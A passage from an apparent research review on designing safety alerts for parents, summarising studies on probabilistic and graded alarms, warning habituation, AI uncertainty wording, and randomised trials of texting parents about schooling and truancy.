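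Students could also tell from the probabilities which nights were riskier. A fixed statement such as "one in eight of our alerts is real" would give a parent a reason to stay calm but would not distinguish a strong alert from a weak one. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at persuading people to take precautions, because false certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation could replace the figures.

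Small probabilities are harder to use. LeClerc reports that the figures were less helpful on nights with a 17 to 23 percent chance of freezing, when salting was only just worthwhile. LeClerc also cites research in which people treated probabilities near zero as no risk. Many child-safety alerts may carry similarly low probabilities. A parent who reads "12 percent likely" may feel no need to act, so the figure needs an instruction beside it, such as "ask how she is tonight, even though this is probably a false alarm".

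### Graded alarms

A system can also show how likely an alert is to be true by using different kinds of alert. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 master's students the chemical plant task with one, two or three kinds of alert. Each system sent 68 alerts over 100 containers, and the detector was equally good in all three. The students couldn't check the alerts, but they had practised with the system and knew how often each kind was true.

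| System | Alert | Alerts sent | Share that were true | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two kinds | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three kinds | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts responded to every red alert. They made fewer wrong decisions than students with a single kind of alert, and those with three kinds of alert made the fewest. They improved because they made fewer needless repairs, while the number of faulty containers they let through did not fall significantly.

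The reason is that students answered only one yellow alert on average in the system with three kinds, although about six of the 34 were true. They may have treated yellow as meaning safe. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people might do equally well with a single kind of alert and a stricter threshold. In a school that sorts its alerts into "likely" and "possible", reviewers may respond quickly to the likely ones and never open the possible ones, which in the earlier example included alerts about 30 teenagers in danger.

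Giving people both grades and evidence might prevent that. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that people trusted and complied with graded alarms more than single-level ones. They performed best when they could also check the alarms against other data. A school could give reviewers the flagged text behind a "possible" alert and time to read it. Parents who receive no evidence would probably be better off with one kind of alert and a clear request to talk to their child, because they may take a "possible" label as permission to ignore the alert.

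### Seeing the same warning again

People can also stop noticing warnings that are accurate. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied this habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Ebert (2023) reports in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* that the brain's response to a computer security warning had already fallen by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. It fell more for security warnings than for images of ordinary software. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes another study, in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to two within three showings.

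Less brain activity doesn't prove that a person will make a worse decision. Someone who recognises a warning may need less time to read it, and Fox School of Business (2017) notes that the brain doesn't need to use its full resources on everything. The researchers therefore followed people for longer and also recorded their behaviour.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Some warnings always looked the same, while others looked different each time. Attention to the unchanging warnings fell over the week, and partial recovery overnight did not make up for the decline (researchers' account in Boing Boing, *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings*, 2018). The changing warnings held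 attention much better, and four variations were enough to achieve this.

In the three-week field experiment, Vance and colleagues asked people to download Android apps that displayed permission warnings. At the end, nearly 80 percent of those who saw warnings whose design changed were still behaving safely, compared with 55 percent of those who saw the same design each time. This is the most useful of the repetition results for alert designers because the experiment measured what people did on phones over weeks, rather than where they looked in a laboratory. However, the result is limited to warnings that arrive one after another during a routine task.

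Varied designs would therefore suit a school reviewer who opens alerts every day, but they could do harm in a parent's inbox. A parent who has never received an alert hasn't had the chance to get used to them, and may mistake an email about suicide for a scam if it looks different from the company's other messages. A stable sender name and layout would help a parent recognise a genuine alert. Even for frequent warnings, the researchers don't recommend constantly changing the design. In Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), Vance advised designers to be as "judicious as possible" with the number of warnings and said that the variations should hold attention without annoying people.

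Habituation can also spread between messages. Citing work by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, *When information security depends on font size* reports that people may tune out a new warning because it resembles familiar notifications. Similarly, Ebert describes how people who learn to ignore security warnings on one computer system also ignore them on others. This may be the main way habituation affects parents, so a school that sends safety alerts and everyday notices through one app should at least give them different sounds and layouts.

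### Obedience without understanding

A warning works only if people respond sensibly after noticing it. In one experiment that Ebert describes, 53 percent of participants clicked past security warnings on a banking site and typed in their passwords. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* tested warnings about fraud in mobile payments and found that people took longer to respond when a warning appeared. The delay was greatest when the risk was moderate and smaller when it was low or high. It is encouraging that people paused most in the doubtful cases, but a longer pause doesn't always lead to a better choice.

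In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt and colleagues (2015) tried to improve how well people understood and responded to the page that Google's Chrome browser displays when a connection to a website may not be private. They rewrote the text in simpler language, tested understanding with short surveys, and tried the design on ordinary Chrome users. The new page also made the safe choice prominent and put the option to continue behind an extra click, an approach they called "opinionated design".

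The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to the visual cues. But they failed to produce a warning that people understood well. The design could still make users safer even if they didn't understand the threat, and Google adopted it for Chrome.

It is enough for users to obey a browser warning, even without understanding it, because turning back is nearly always safe. They lose a web page and can try again later. Parents who receive an alert have no similarly safe default. In the earlier example, an alert that pushed every parent to search their child's room would push the parents of the 999 safe teenagers as well as the parents of the 135 in danger. Parents can choose a proportionate response only if they understand what the system detected, how likely it is to be wrong and how soon they need to act.

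Opinionated design can still help when the action it promotes does little harm if the alert is false. A designer could make "how to start the conversation" the largest button in the email and put advice about searching a room or calling the police further down, with an explanation of when each is justified. An emergency number would have to stay near the top.

Researchers could test such a design by showing each parent a strong alert, perhaps about a teenager who has described a plan and a date, and a weak one about song lyrics. With a good design, parents would respond differently to the two.

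### When an AI system admits doubt

Experiments with chatbots offer some evidence on how an alert might word its uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Some participants saw AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", while others saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...".

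When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Small changes in wording can evidently matter, so a company should test the exact sentence it plans to send.

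In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) gave 156 people trivia questions with AI answers that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the answers most and performed best when the uncertainty was medium. A parent might likewise dismiss an alert that hedges every sentence, but an alert that sounds certain will lose credibility the first time it is wrong.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) examined whether people could tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. People generally overestimated the accuracy of its default explanations. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

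A hedge in an alert is informative only if it varies with the strength of the evidence. If a company writes "may be related to suicide" in every alert, parents will learn nothing from the word "may". Extra detail can also mislead, because a long summary of a conversation may make a weak alert sound well founded. Each added sentence should help parents judge the danger or respond to it.

The comparison with chatbots is limited because people who doubt a chatbot's answer to a medical or trivia question can rely on what they know or look it up, while a parent who doubts an alert may do nothing. Lower agreement was an improvement in Kim and colleagues' experiment because it protected people from wrong answers, but in a family it could also mean that a parent doesn't act on a true alert. An alert that admits doubt should therefore still be firm about the next step, as in "We may be wrong about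 this, but please talk to him today."

### One alert a year

The students in the alarm experiments had far more practice than any parent will get from, say, one alert a year. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, they made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake, before the researchers told them the system's true accuracy. The experiments therefore show how people respond once they know an alarm's record, not how they respond to a first alert.

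A parent may even overreact to an alert that an experienced reviewer would underreact to. LeClerc cites research in which people gave too much weight to small probabilities when they read about a single gamble, but judged rare events less likely after experiencing repeated trials. If the same is true of alerts, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alerts may underreact to the next one, while a parent who reads that there is a 12 percent chance of danger may panic. A designer who relies on an experiment with a hundred alarms could then make the parent's message more alarming when it should be calmer.

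The stakes were also tiny. A wrong decision in the graded-alarm experiment cost two points, or four euro cents. People might take a warning about their own child far more seriously, but frightened people might also read a probability less carefully than students playing a game. It is hard to predict how these effects would combine. Researchers can't ethically tell parents that their child may be suicidal to test their reaction, and parents who know the alert is imaginary won't feel the same fear.

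The longest warning experiment lasted only three weeks. Attention partly recovers overnight, so it would probably recover fully in a year, and an annual alert is unlikely to become boring. Distrust could last much longer, because a parent may remember one humiliating false alarm for years. None of these experiments can show how quickly that memory fades or whether a later true alert restores trust.

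The laboratory participants also could not easily walk away. Researchers paid them or gave them course credit, and the next alarm arrived whether they liked the system or not. In the chemical plant experiment, another container came along about ten seconds after a mistake. Parents, however, can mute an app, and teenagers can unlink an account. If an alert about an essay on *Hamlet* leads a mother to search her daughter's room, the daughter may move to a different chatbot before the next alert.

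## Trials with parents: how often to write and how much to say

In several trials of text-messaging programmes, researchers randomly assigned parents to different messages and followed the families for weeks or months. Parents who tired of the messages could reply "stop", an option the students in the alarm experiments did not have. The messages were about reading and schoolwork rather than danger, but parents received them in daily life, among the other messages on their phones.

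### One, three or five texts a week

Cortes, Fricke and colleagues (2018), in *Too Little or Too Much?*, varied the number of texts that 3,473 parents of four-year-olds in Dallas received during a school year. About 95 percent of the children came from disadvantaged families, and nearly two-thirds of the parents chose to get the texts in Spanish. The programme, which ran from mid-November to late June, aimed to help parents teach early reading skills at home. These are the messages from a week about letters:

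| Day | One text a week | Three texts a week | Five texts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | | Fact: "Children need to know letters to learn how to read & write." | Same fact |
| Tuesday | | | Tip: find the first letter of the child's name on signs and in magazines |
| Wednesday | Tip: find the first letter of the child's name on signs and in magazines | Same tip as the one-text group | Tip: point to each letter in the name and ask what sound it makes |
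| Thursday | | | Tip: name the letters on a stop sign |
| Friday | | Encouragement: "Keep pointing out letters", then ask what sound each letter in the name makes | Encouragement, with another activity about letter sounds |

The original programme used the three-text schedule, and 5 percent of parents on that schedule opted out. The opt-out rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with five texts and 2.0 points lower with one. The differences were largest among parents whose children had scored in the lowest quarter on a reading-skills test before the texts began. Compared with three texts, those parents were 4.9 points more likely to opt out with five and 4.4 points less likely to opt out with one.

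Parents who received one text stayed longer, but in a survey after the programme ended they reported doing several activities, such as practising word sounds or asking children about their day, less often than parents who had received three. The differences ranged from 0.22 to 0.36 standard deviations. A drop of 0.3 would move a parent from the middle of the group to about the 38th percentile. Parents who received five texts also reported reading to their children less, but their average across all the activities was not reliably lower. Only 18.6 percent of parents completed the survey, and they were describing their own behaviour, so these results are much weaker evidence than the opt-out figures.

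Children's average test scores did not differ between the three schedules. Among children who started in the lowest quarter, however, those whose parents got one text scored 0.15 standard deviations below those whose parents got three. Children in the middle half scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher with one text than with three, but that result is less certain because different numbers of children in each group missed the final test. Five texts made no reliable difference to overall scores at any starting level.

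Cortes and colleagues varied the content of the texts as well as the number, so their trial can't show that the number alone made three texts better than one for the families who most need help. Parents who got one text received a single activity, with no reason for doing it and no praise. Three texts included a reason, praise and two activities, and five texts included four activities. In the one-text group, children in the lowest quarter may have done worse because their parents heard from the programme less often, or because those parents weren't told why letters matter. Parents who left the five-text group may have disliked getting so many texts or being given so many activities.

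Telling these explanations apart would require more trial groups. One could receive the fact, the tip and the encouragement in a single weekly message, and another could receive three short texts that together contain no more than the single tip. Designers of safety alerts need this comparison to decide whether to put the evidence and the advice in one email or several.

### What opting out measures

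Opt-outs are useful to researchers because the texting platform records them for every parent, including those who ignore surveys. They also reduce the number of parents a district can reach by text. If a district with 10,000 parents moved from three texts a week to five and got the Dallas result, about 290 more parents would opt out.

A low opt-out rate, though, doesn't always mean that a programme works. Among families in the lowest quarter, parents were least likely to opt out when they received one text, but their children learned the least on that schedule.

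Opt-out rates also don't count parents who stay enrolled but stop reading. In the survey, parents who got five texts reported reading them less often than parents who got three, as alert fatigue would predict. But parents who got one text also reported reading theirs less often than parents who got three, which fatigue can't explain. Perhaps a tip without a reason seemed less worth opening. Parents who got five texts were not significantly more likely to complain of too many, so a company that relied on asking parents might not have noticed that they were reading less.

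If a school sends reading tips and safety alerts from the same number, a parent who replies "stop" to the tips may switch off the alerts without realising it. Schools can avoid this by letting parents unsubscribe from each kind separately.

### A steady stream of automated alerts

The Dallas texts went out on a fixed schedule, whatever the child was doing. Bergman and Chan (2021), in *Leveraging Parents through Low-Cost Technology*, tested messages closer to alerts, which software sent only when it found a problem. The trial covered 1,137 students in 22 middle and high schools in West Virginia. The software read the teachers' online gradebook and texted parents at 4 p.m. On Mondays it listed the assignments a child had missed in the past week, and on Wednesdays it listed the classes missed in that time. On the last Friday of the month it reported any course average below 70 percent. A parent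 might learn that Emma had three missing assignments in algebra, with a link to the school's website.

Families assigned to the alerts received 52 of them on average during the first school year. More than a quarter received none, so the others averaged about 70. Only nine parents, less than 2 percent, asked for the messages to stop. In an end-of-year survey, about 98 percent of the parents assigned to alerts wanted such texts in future, compared with 95 percent of the other parents.

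The alerts also reduced course failures by 27 percent, from about one per student, and students attended 12 percent more classes. Scores on ordinary class tests rose by 0.10 standard deviations, but scores on the state's standardised tests did not improve. Bergman and Chan suggest that students may not have taken the state tests seriously, since the results did not affect their grades and high-school students spent about 80 minutes on exams designed to take 210.

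This is probably partly because parents contacted the school. About 33 percent of parents without alerts did so at least once in a semester, and the alerts raised that share by 12 percentage points. Parents also became better at estimating their child's maths grade, but not the number of missed assignments, although the software counted those for them every week. Fewer parents believed their child had missed none, but many still got the number wrong, so people can evidently act on an alert without remembering its details.

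Nearly all the academic benefit went to high-school students and students with below-average grades. Middle-school students attended somewhat more classes, but this could have been due to chance, and they failed about as many courses as before. Parents of high-school students received roughly 50 percent more alerts because their children had more problems. Those problems also left more room for improvement, so the larger benefit doesn't show that more alerts work better.

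Few parents left after dozens of messages containing bad news, most likely because the alerts were accurate. When a teacher marks a child absent, the child has nearly always missed the class, whereas only 12 percent of the detector's alerts about teenagers in danger in the earlier example were true. The messages to parents also named a specific problem that they could raise with the child or the school that evening. Volume alone therefore does not necessarily make parents give up on alerts. However, Bergman and Chan did not vary the frequency, so 20 alerts might have worked as well as 52.

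The parents were also unusually willing to take part, since only about 10 percent of the households that the researchers tried to recruit ended up in the trial. But Bergman and Chan cite a later trial in Washington, DC, in which fewer than 5 percent of automatically enrolled parents opted out, so low opt-out rates are not limited to volunteers.

The effects lasted into a second year, even though severe floods had disrupted the schools in between. The reductions in course failures and the gains in attendance were about as large as in the first year. The main results are totals for each year, though, so the response could have been strong in autumn and weaker by spring. *Reducing Parent-School Information Gaps and Improving Education Outcomes* (Berlinski, Busso and colleagues, 2022) also found lasting benefits in an 18-month trial in Chile, in which parents received weekly and monthly texts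 about attendance, grades and behaviour. Average maths scores rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and the share of students who attended enough to move up a grade rose by 4.7 percentage points.

### Reminders without any news

Parents may respond to an alert because of the facts in it, or just because it makes them think about their child's schooling. Bettinger, Cunha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with about 19,300 ninth-grade students in 287 schools in São Paulo, Brazil (*Are the Effects of Informational Interventions Driven by Salience?*, 2021). The final version of the paper is *When the Effects of Informational Interventions Are Driven by Salience* (Lichand, Cunha and colleagues, 2026).

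For 18 weeks, maths teachers recorded their students' attendance, punctuality and homework. Some parents received texts with facts about their own child, such as "Nina missed between 3 and 5 math classes over the last 3 weeks." Others received a general reminder of about the same length, such as "It is important that Nina attends every math class." The remaining parents received nothing. Texts went out only when the teacher had entered the data, about two-thirds of the time, so parents in the first two groups typically got about 12 texts.

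Compared with schools where no parent received texts, texting parents the facts raised attendance by 2.1 percentage points and maths test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, and a third fewer students had to repeat the year. General reminders worked about as well, with effects 89 to 126 percent as large. Only the parents who received the facts became better at estimating how often their child missed class, but students in both groups reported that their parents asked about school more and encouraged them more to study.

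Neither kind of message lost its effect during the trial. The attendance gain from the reminders grew from 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of the school year to 2.1 in the fourth. The researchers had varied the wording of the reminders so that parents would not treat them as spam. The variation was modest, since the reminders in the script in Lichand and colleagues' appendix begin to repeat after nine weeks with small changes.

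These results complicate the case for detailed alerts. If a general reminder can get parents to ask questions, a company could protect the child's privacy by prompting parents without revealing anything the child wrote. But an alert about a specific danger still has to report the danger. Brazilian parents could find out about absences by asking the child or the school, whereas a parent can't easily discover that a daughter has described a suicide plan to a chatbot. Bettinger and colleagues caution that reminders may do little when people cannot obtain the important information on their own.

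Another version of the Brazilian texts also told parents how many classes most of the child's classmates had missed. Maths test scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations with this version, about 50 percent more than with the child's record alone, though the difference from the general reminders could have been due to chance. A comparison might be worth an extra sentence in a safety alert too, because a parent who reads that a teenager used a chatbot for nine hours last week can't judge the number without knowing what is usual.

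### Is there a best frequency?

The Brazilian team also compared one, two and three texts a week in a separate group of schools. The single text suggested something to do with the child, such as asking what he or she dislikes about school. A second weekly text added a motivating fact and a third added encouragement, so the content changed along with the number of texts, as it had in Dallas.

*Reminders to parents can improve student outcomes* (VoxDev, 2026) reports that more frequent messages had substantially larger effects. This is accurate for three texts a week compared with one. Three texts raised maths attendance by 2.7 percentage points, about 50 percent more than one text did, and the gain in Portuguese grades grew from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations. In maths, however, two texts did nearly as well as three for attendance and equally well for grades, which matters to a district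 choosing between two and three.

A Danish trial of three texts a week had a much less encouraging result. Lau's *When Reminders Backfire* summarises the trial, in which Andersen and Hansen (2025) studied 570 parents who wanted to read more with their children but kept forgetting. In one half of the design, parents received either three reminders a week for nine weeks or none, and an online reading platform recorded how often they logged in and opened books. Parents who received reminders used the platform more in the first week, but by the second week the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the reminders had no lasting effect.

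With 570 parents, the researchers could have missed a small lasting effect, and some families may have read paper books, which the platform didn't record. Still, these parents had the problem that a reminder should solve, and the benefit seems to have disappeared within two weeks.

Andersen and Hansen also asked 3,144 parents how likely they were to read with their child that evening. Compared with parents who imagined no message, those who imagined getting a reminder said they were less likely to read, and those who imagined getting advice said they were more likely. Reminders appealed more to motivated parents who doubted their ability, and less to confident parents. Imagined reactions are weak evidence about behaviour, but these are consistent with the idea that people dislike being told to do something they already know how to do.

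That explanation would also account for much of the difference between the trials. The Dallas texts offered new activities each week, and the West Virginia alerts reported new problems. The Danish parents already knew that they wanted to read more, so later reminders presumably told them nothing new. The general reminders in São Paulo fit the explanation less well, because they kept working although they contained no news about the child. They may have prompted parents to look for news themselves. Parents who received them seemed to become more aware of whether their child's maths grade was rising or falling, although this could have been due to chance.

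The trials do not support a single best number of texts a week. In Dallas, one text a week produced the fewest opt-outs, three produced the most reported activity at home, and the number made no difference to the average child's test score. In Brazil, two or three a week worked better than one, but nobody tested five. In Denmark, three a week achieved little after the first week. The Dallas result does show that a programme can send too many messages even when parents have signed up for them and like the subject. The limit seems to depend on what each message adds, but researchers have not yet tested that separately from the number of messages.

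### From reading tips to frightening alerts

A reading programme can send more tips each week without the tips getting worse, but a safety service that sends more alerts by lowering its threshold also makes a larger share of them false. Parents would probably tire of extra safety alerts sooner than of extra reading tips.

Messages in these trials were also far more frequent than safety alerts would be. The smallest Dallas programme sent about 32 texts in one school year. With the detector in the earlier example, a parent of one teenager would take more than half a century to receive that many alerts. Trials of weekly messages can't show how a parent would react to the second alert in four years, especially if the first was false.

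The trials' results are also averages over many messages. A parent in West Virginia who missed one text about algebra would get another the following Monday, and the child could still pass the course, but an alert about suicide may come only once. An 80 percent response rate would be excellent for homework messages but alarmingly low for emergency alerts. None of these trials measured how many parents acted on a particular message within an hour.

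The findings apply better to the messages parents receive between rare alerts than to the alerts themselves. Bergman and Chan worry that once schools see that texts get parents' attention, they will send routine notices by text until parents ignore all of them. Each department may have a good reason for its messages, so someone at the school needs to be responsible for how many are sent in total.

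Regular messages might also help with the long silences between alerts, when parents may assume that all is well. A company could send a short note every few months suggesting a question to ask a teenager about life online. This idea is plausible because parents who received the São Paulo reminders asked more questions, even though the texts told them nothing about their child. The Danish trial is a reason to keep such notes infrequent and to suggest something different each time. Regular notes also have drawbacks that test scores don't measure. The Brazilian researchers point out that drawing attention to one subject takes it away from another. A parent who is regularly reminded of self-harm may also worry more and enjoy the child's company less.

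In the Dallas trial, parents who received only an instruction seem to have done less than parents who also learned the reason for it, so an alert such as "talk to your child today" should probably explain why. Four activities a week were no better than two, so a long list of things to do may not help. These hints come from parents who were teaching the alphabet, and a frightened parent may need more reassurance or be able to absorb less.

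A company could test the regular notes without staging a false emergency. It would randomly assign families who already receive alerts to get a note every three months or no notes, then record how quickly parents open the next real alert and whether they stay enrolled. Because alerts are rare, the trial would need many thousands of families and probably several years, which only the companies that run these services could manage.

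## Trials with parents: wording and enrolment

Many school districts have to write to parents about truancy anyway, so researchers can change the wording at almost no cost. Lasky-Fink, Robinson and colleagues did this in a large urban district between November 2015 and February 2016, in *Using Behavioral Insights to Improve School Administrative Communications*. Their results cover 131,312 students, far more than any of the texting trials. A truancy notice is also more like a safety alert than a reading tip is, because parents didn't sign up for it, it brings bad news about their child, and they are expected to act on it.

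### Seven versions of a truancy letter

Under state law, students are truant once they have missed school, or more than 30 minutes of it, three times in a year without a valid excuse. The district's standard truancy letter to parents was 382 words long, including seven points of legally required text, and was written at a 10th-grade reading level. The researchers wrote six new versions at a fifth-grade reading level, kept the main message under 150 words, and moved the legal text into small print at the bottom.

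Rogers and Chang (2018), in *Improved CA Notice of Truancy*, published a new letter for California schools that puts the legal text in a sidebar, so the two styles appear on one page:

| Subject | Legally required text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's role | "obligated to compel the attendance of the pupil" | "We need your help"; "your partnership is critical" |
| What could happen | Parents "may be guilty of an infraction and subject to prosecution" | The student may fail classes or drop out |
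| Why three absences matter | The law now considers the student truant | "just a couple days each month adds up" |

The new letters therefore still threatened parents with prosecution, but less prominently. The trial can't show what would have happened if the district had dropped the threat altogether.

Parents who got the standard letter had children who missed 3.51 days on average in the following month or so. The other versions compare with that figure as follows:

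| Letter | What the researchers changed | Difference in days absent |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Plain language, the number of absences and the harm that missing school can do | 0.05 fewer (could be chance) |
| Efficacy | Simplified letter, plus a message that parents can make a difference | 0.02 fewer (could be chance) |
| Add-up | Efficacy letter, plus a warning that one or two absences a month add up | 0.08 fewer |
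| Add-up, superintendent | Signed by the head of the district instead of the school's principal | 0.08 fewer |
| Add-up, tips | A sheet of attendance tips in the envelope | 0.07 fewer |
| Benefits | Add-up letter, with the benefits of attending in place of the harm of absence | 0.02 more (could be chance) |

Together, the three Add-up letters reduced absences by 0.07 days, or about 2 percent. The district would have to send about 14 letters to gain one day of attendance. The effect on any one child is tiny, but the district was already paying for the postage.

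Lasky-Fink and colleagues also describe the gain as a 40 percent improvement, which sounds much larger because it compares the gain with the effect of the standard letter, not with the number of absences. Every family in the trial got a letter, so the researchers could not measure the standard letter's effect. They assumed that it prevented 0.2 days of absence, the average for mailings in earlier attendance trials, and the gain of 0.074 days is 37 percent of that. If the standard letter prevented only 0.1 days, the same gain would be a 74 percent improvement. Rogers and Chang, writing before the results came out, put the improvement at around 20 percent. The absolute figure is a better guide to how much to expect from a rewrite.

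Even that figure depends on what counts as an absence. The researchers planned to count only days when a student missed every class. They later added days with attendance missing for at least one class, because the district counts those as absences too. On the original measure, the Add-up letters reduced absences by 1.3 percent, or about 0.03 days.

### Whether the extra sentences helped

The researchers conclude that simple language may be necessary but is not enough, which is a reasonable guess that the trial supports only weakly. The Add-up letters reliably beat the standard letter and the simplified letter did not, but the Add-up letters did not reliably beat the simplified one. The gap between them was about 0.02 days. On the proportional scale used for the main tests, the basic Add-up letter cut absences by 2.1 percent and the simplified letter by 0.9 percent, a wider gap that chance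 could still explain. The researchers also did not test adding the warning about absences adding up to the old legalistic letter, where it might have worked too.

Telling parents that they could make a difference had no measurable effect beyond that of plain language. Parents tend to underestimate both how many days their child has missed and how much a few days matter, so if the warning did help, it may be because it corrected those mistakes. A safety alert could also correct a mistake, such as the belief that a teenager who seems cheerful at dinner can't be in trouble.

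Neither the superintendent's signature nor the sheet of tips improved the Add-up letter, so a company might reasonably hesitate to attach a page of advice to every alert. But advice may help more in an alert about suicide, because the parent may not know what to do, whereas the parent of a truant child already knows roughly what has to happen.

About 70 percent of the letters' effect came in the first ten school days, which the researchers take as a sign that it may fade quickly. But about half of all absences also fell in those ten days, so the effect probably faded less than it seems.

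The California Department of Education has since gone further than the trial. Its *Sample Truancy Letter*, last reviewed in August 2025, also opens with "We need your help", but does not mention prosecution. It offers mental health support, asks parents to call, text or email, invites them to report wrongly recorded absences, and promises that the school will follow up if they don't reply. Lasky-Fink and colleagues did not test these additions. Inviting parents to report mistakes would suit safety alerts particularly well, because it gives parents who receive a wrong alert an alternative to ignoring the next one.

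### Good news or bad news

The Benefits letter did no better than the standard letter and reliably worse than the basic Add-up letter, which suggests that parents respond more to a warning about harm than to a promise of benefits. A trial for the US Department of Education, reported in *Can Texting Parents Improve Attendance in Elementary School?* (Heppen, Kurki and Brown, 2020), found no such difference. The analysis covered 23,133 students at 108 elementary schools in four large urban districts during the 2017–18 school year. One group of families got no study texts. The others got a reminder every Sunday and, on any day their child was absent, a text with the number of days missed so far. For some of these families the texts stressed benefits, such as learning "important reading and math skills", and for the rest they stressed consequences, such as being "less likely to graduate from high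 school".

By the end of the autumn, nearly 20 percent of students in the group without texts were chronically absent, meaning they had missed at least a tenth of school days. Both kinds of text lowered that share by about 2 percentage points. Among students with a history of high absence, both lowered it by 4 to 5 points, from 40.7 percent.

The children's ages might explain why the two trials disagree. Heppen and colleagues studied only elementary schools, while more than half of the students in the letter trial were in high school. In that trial, the basic Add-up letter beat the Benefits letter by 0.13 days among high-school students but by only 0.04 days among younger ones. Those estimates are rough, because each covers only part of the sample. Alternatively, same-day news of an absence may matter so much more to parents than the sentence after it that they hardly notice how the school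 frames the rest.

Neither trial's "negative" wording was frightening in the way a safety alert is. The consequences texts described poor outcomes years away and did not threaten punishment. The trials give a company no reason to make an alert about self-harm sound more serious than the evidence supports.

Kraft and Rogers (2014), in *The Underutilized Potential of Teacher-to-Parent Communication*, tested praise against criticism more directly. In a summer programme for high-school students who had failed courses, teachers sent some parents a sentence each week about what their child was doing well and others a sentence about what the child needed to improve. The remaining parents received nothing. In the two message groups combined, 9.3 percent of students failed to earn their course credit, compared with 15.8 percent of students whose parents got no messages. Most of the gain came from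 fewer students dropping out.

*Summer School is Coming, Get Parents Involved*, the researchers' account in Education Next, gives an example of each type of message. One parent read that Jamaal had "stayed focused in class all week". Another read that Kirk had not handed in his homework, and was asked to follow up with him. The messages about improvement seemed to work better, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. It covered 435 students, according to Rebora's *Study* (2015) in the trade newspaper Education Week.

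Besides differing in tone, the messages about improvement were far more likely to name something specific that a parent could deal with, such as a missing assignment. Unlike Jamaal's mother, who could only say well done, Kirk's mother knew what to ask that evening. Students in the improvement group were also more likely to report talking with a parent about how to do better. To separate the effect of tone from that of usefulness, a school would need to send some parents praise with a task attached ("Jamaal's essay plan is good; ask him to show you the first page") and others criticism without one.

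Giving parents a task is probably the part worth copying in a safety alert, as in "At 9:10 last night, Maya wrote about hurting herself. Please talk to her before school."

### When a person takes over from the software

In January, Heppen and colleagues picked out families with a child who had missed more than 8 percent of school days in the autumn despite the texts, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of extra contact. In one group, school staff texted the parents personally and offered help. In the other, parents got an automated request every Sunday to commit to a week of perfect attendance, and automated feedback on Friday.

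Among students with a history of high absence, the chronic absence rate that spring was 4.8 percentage points lower with staff contact than with the automated goals. Among all the students in these families, it was 3.1 points lower, which could have been chance. Staff contact cost little more, at about $8.50 per student for the year compared with about $6.90 for the automated version.

The effect of adding extra contact to the basic texts is less clear. The researchers estimated it by comparing families just above the 8 percent line, who got the extra contact, with families just below it, who did not. The extra contact lowered chronic absence by 5.5 points among students with a history of high absence but made no reliable difference overall. This comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, and it provides little evidence about children who were absent far more than 8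 percent of the time.

The automated goals also led more parents to unsubscribe. Parents of 20 percent of the students in that group did so during the year, compared with 14 percent in the group with staff contact. Software sent roughly twice as many texts as staff did, so parents may have objected to the number of messages, the weekly request for a promise, or both. Parents of only about 30 percent of the students ever committed to a perfect week, and those parents did so for only about 4 of the 22 weeks.

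A school could use the same approach for safety alerts by sending an automated message first and having a counsellor phone any parent who doesn't reply. Calling every family would take too much staff time, but it may be that only a few need a call. The school would have to follow up much faster than in the attendance trial, where a family could wait three months to hear from a person. After an alert about suicide, the counsellor should call within hours, and in the most serious cases should call before the automated message is sent.

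Better wording also can't help if the message never arrives. In this trial, the texting platform recorded 74 percent of messages as delivered to at least one parent, and about 15 percent of students began the year with no working mobile number on file for any parent. For safety alerts, a school should check parents' phone numbers before it works on the wording.

### How parents come to receive alerts at all

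The largest effect in any of these trials came from the way parents joined. Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers, in *Simplification and defaults affect adoption and impact of technology*, studied 6,976 students at 12 middle and high schools in Washington, DC, in the first half of 2015. The schools were introducing weekly texts about missed classes, missing assignments and low grades, much like the alerts in West Virginia. The researchers randomly assigned parents to different ways of signing up:

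| Route | What the parent had to do | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Call the school for account details, then turn the texts on through a website | 0.8% |
| Simplified | Reply "START" to a text | 11.3% |
| Automatic | Nothing, or reply "STOP" to leave | 94.8% |

A fourth group could sign up on the website but heard nothing about the service. The percentages cover only parents who received the invitation, and about a third of families had no valid mobile number on file. Of everyone assigned to automatic enrolment, about 63 percent ended up enrolled and reachable.

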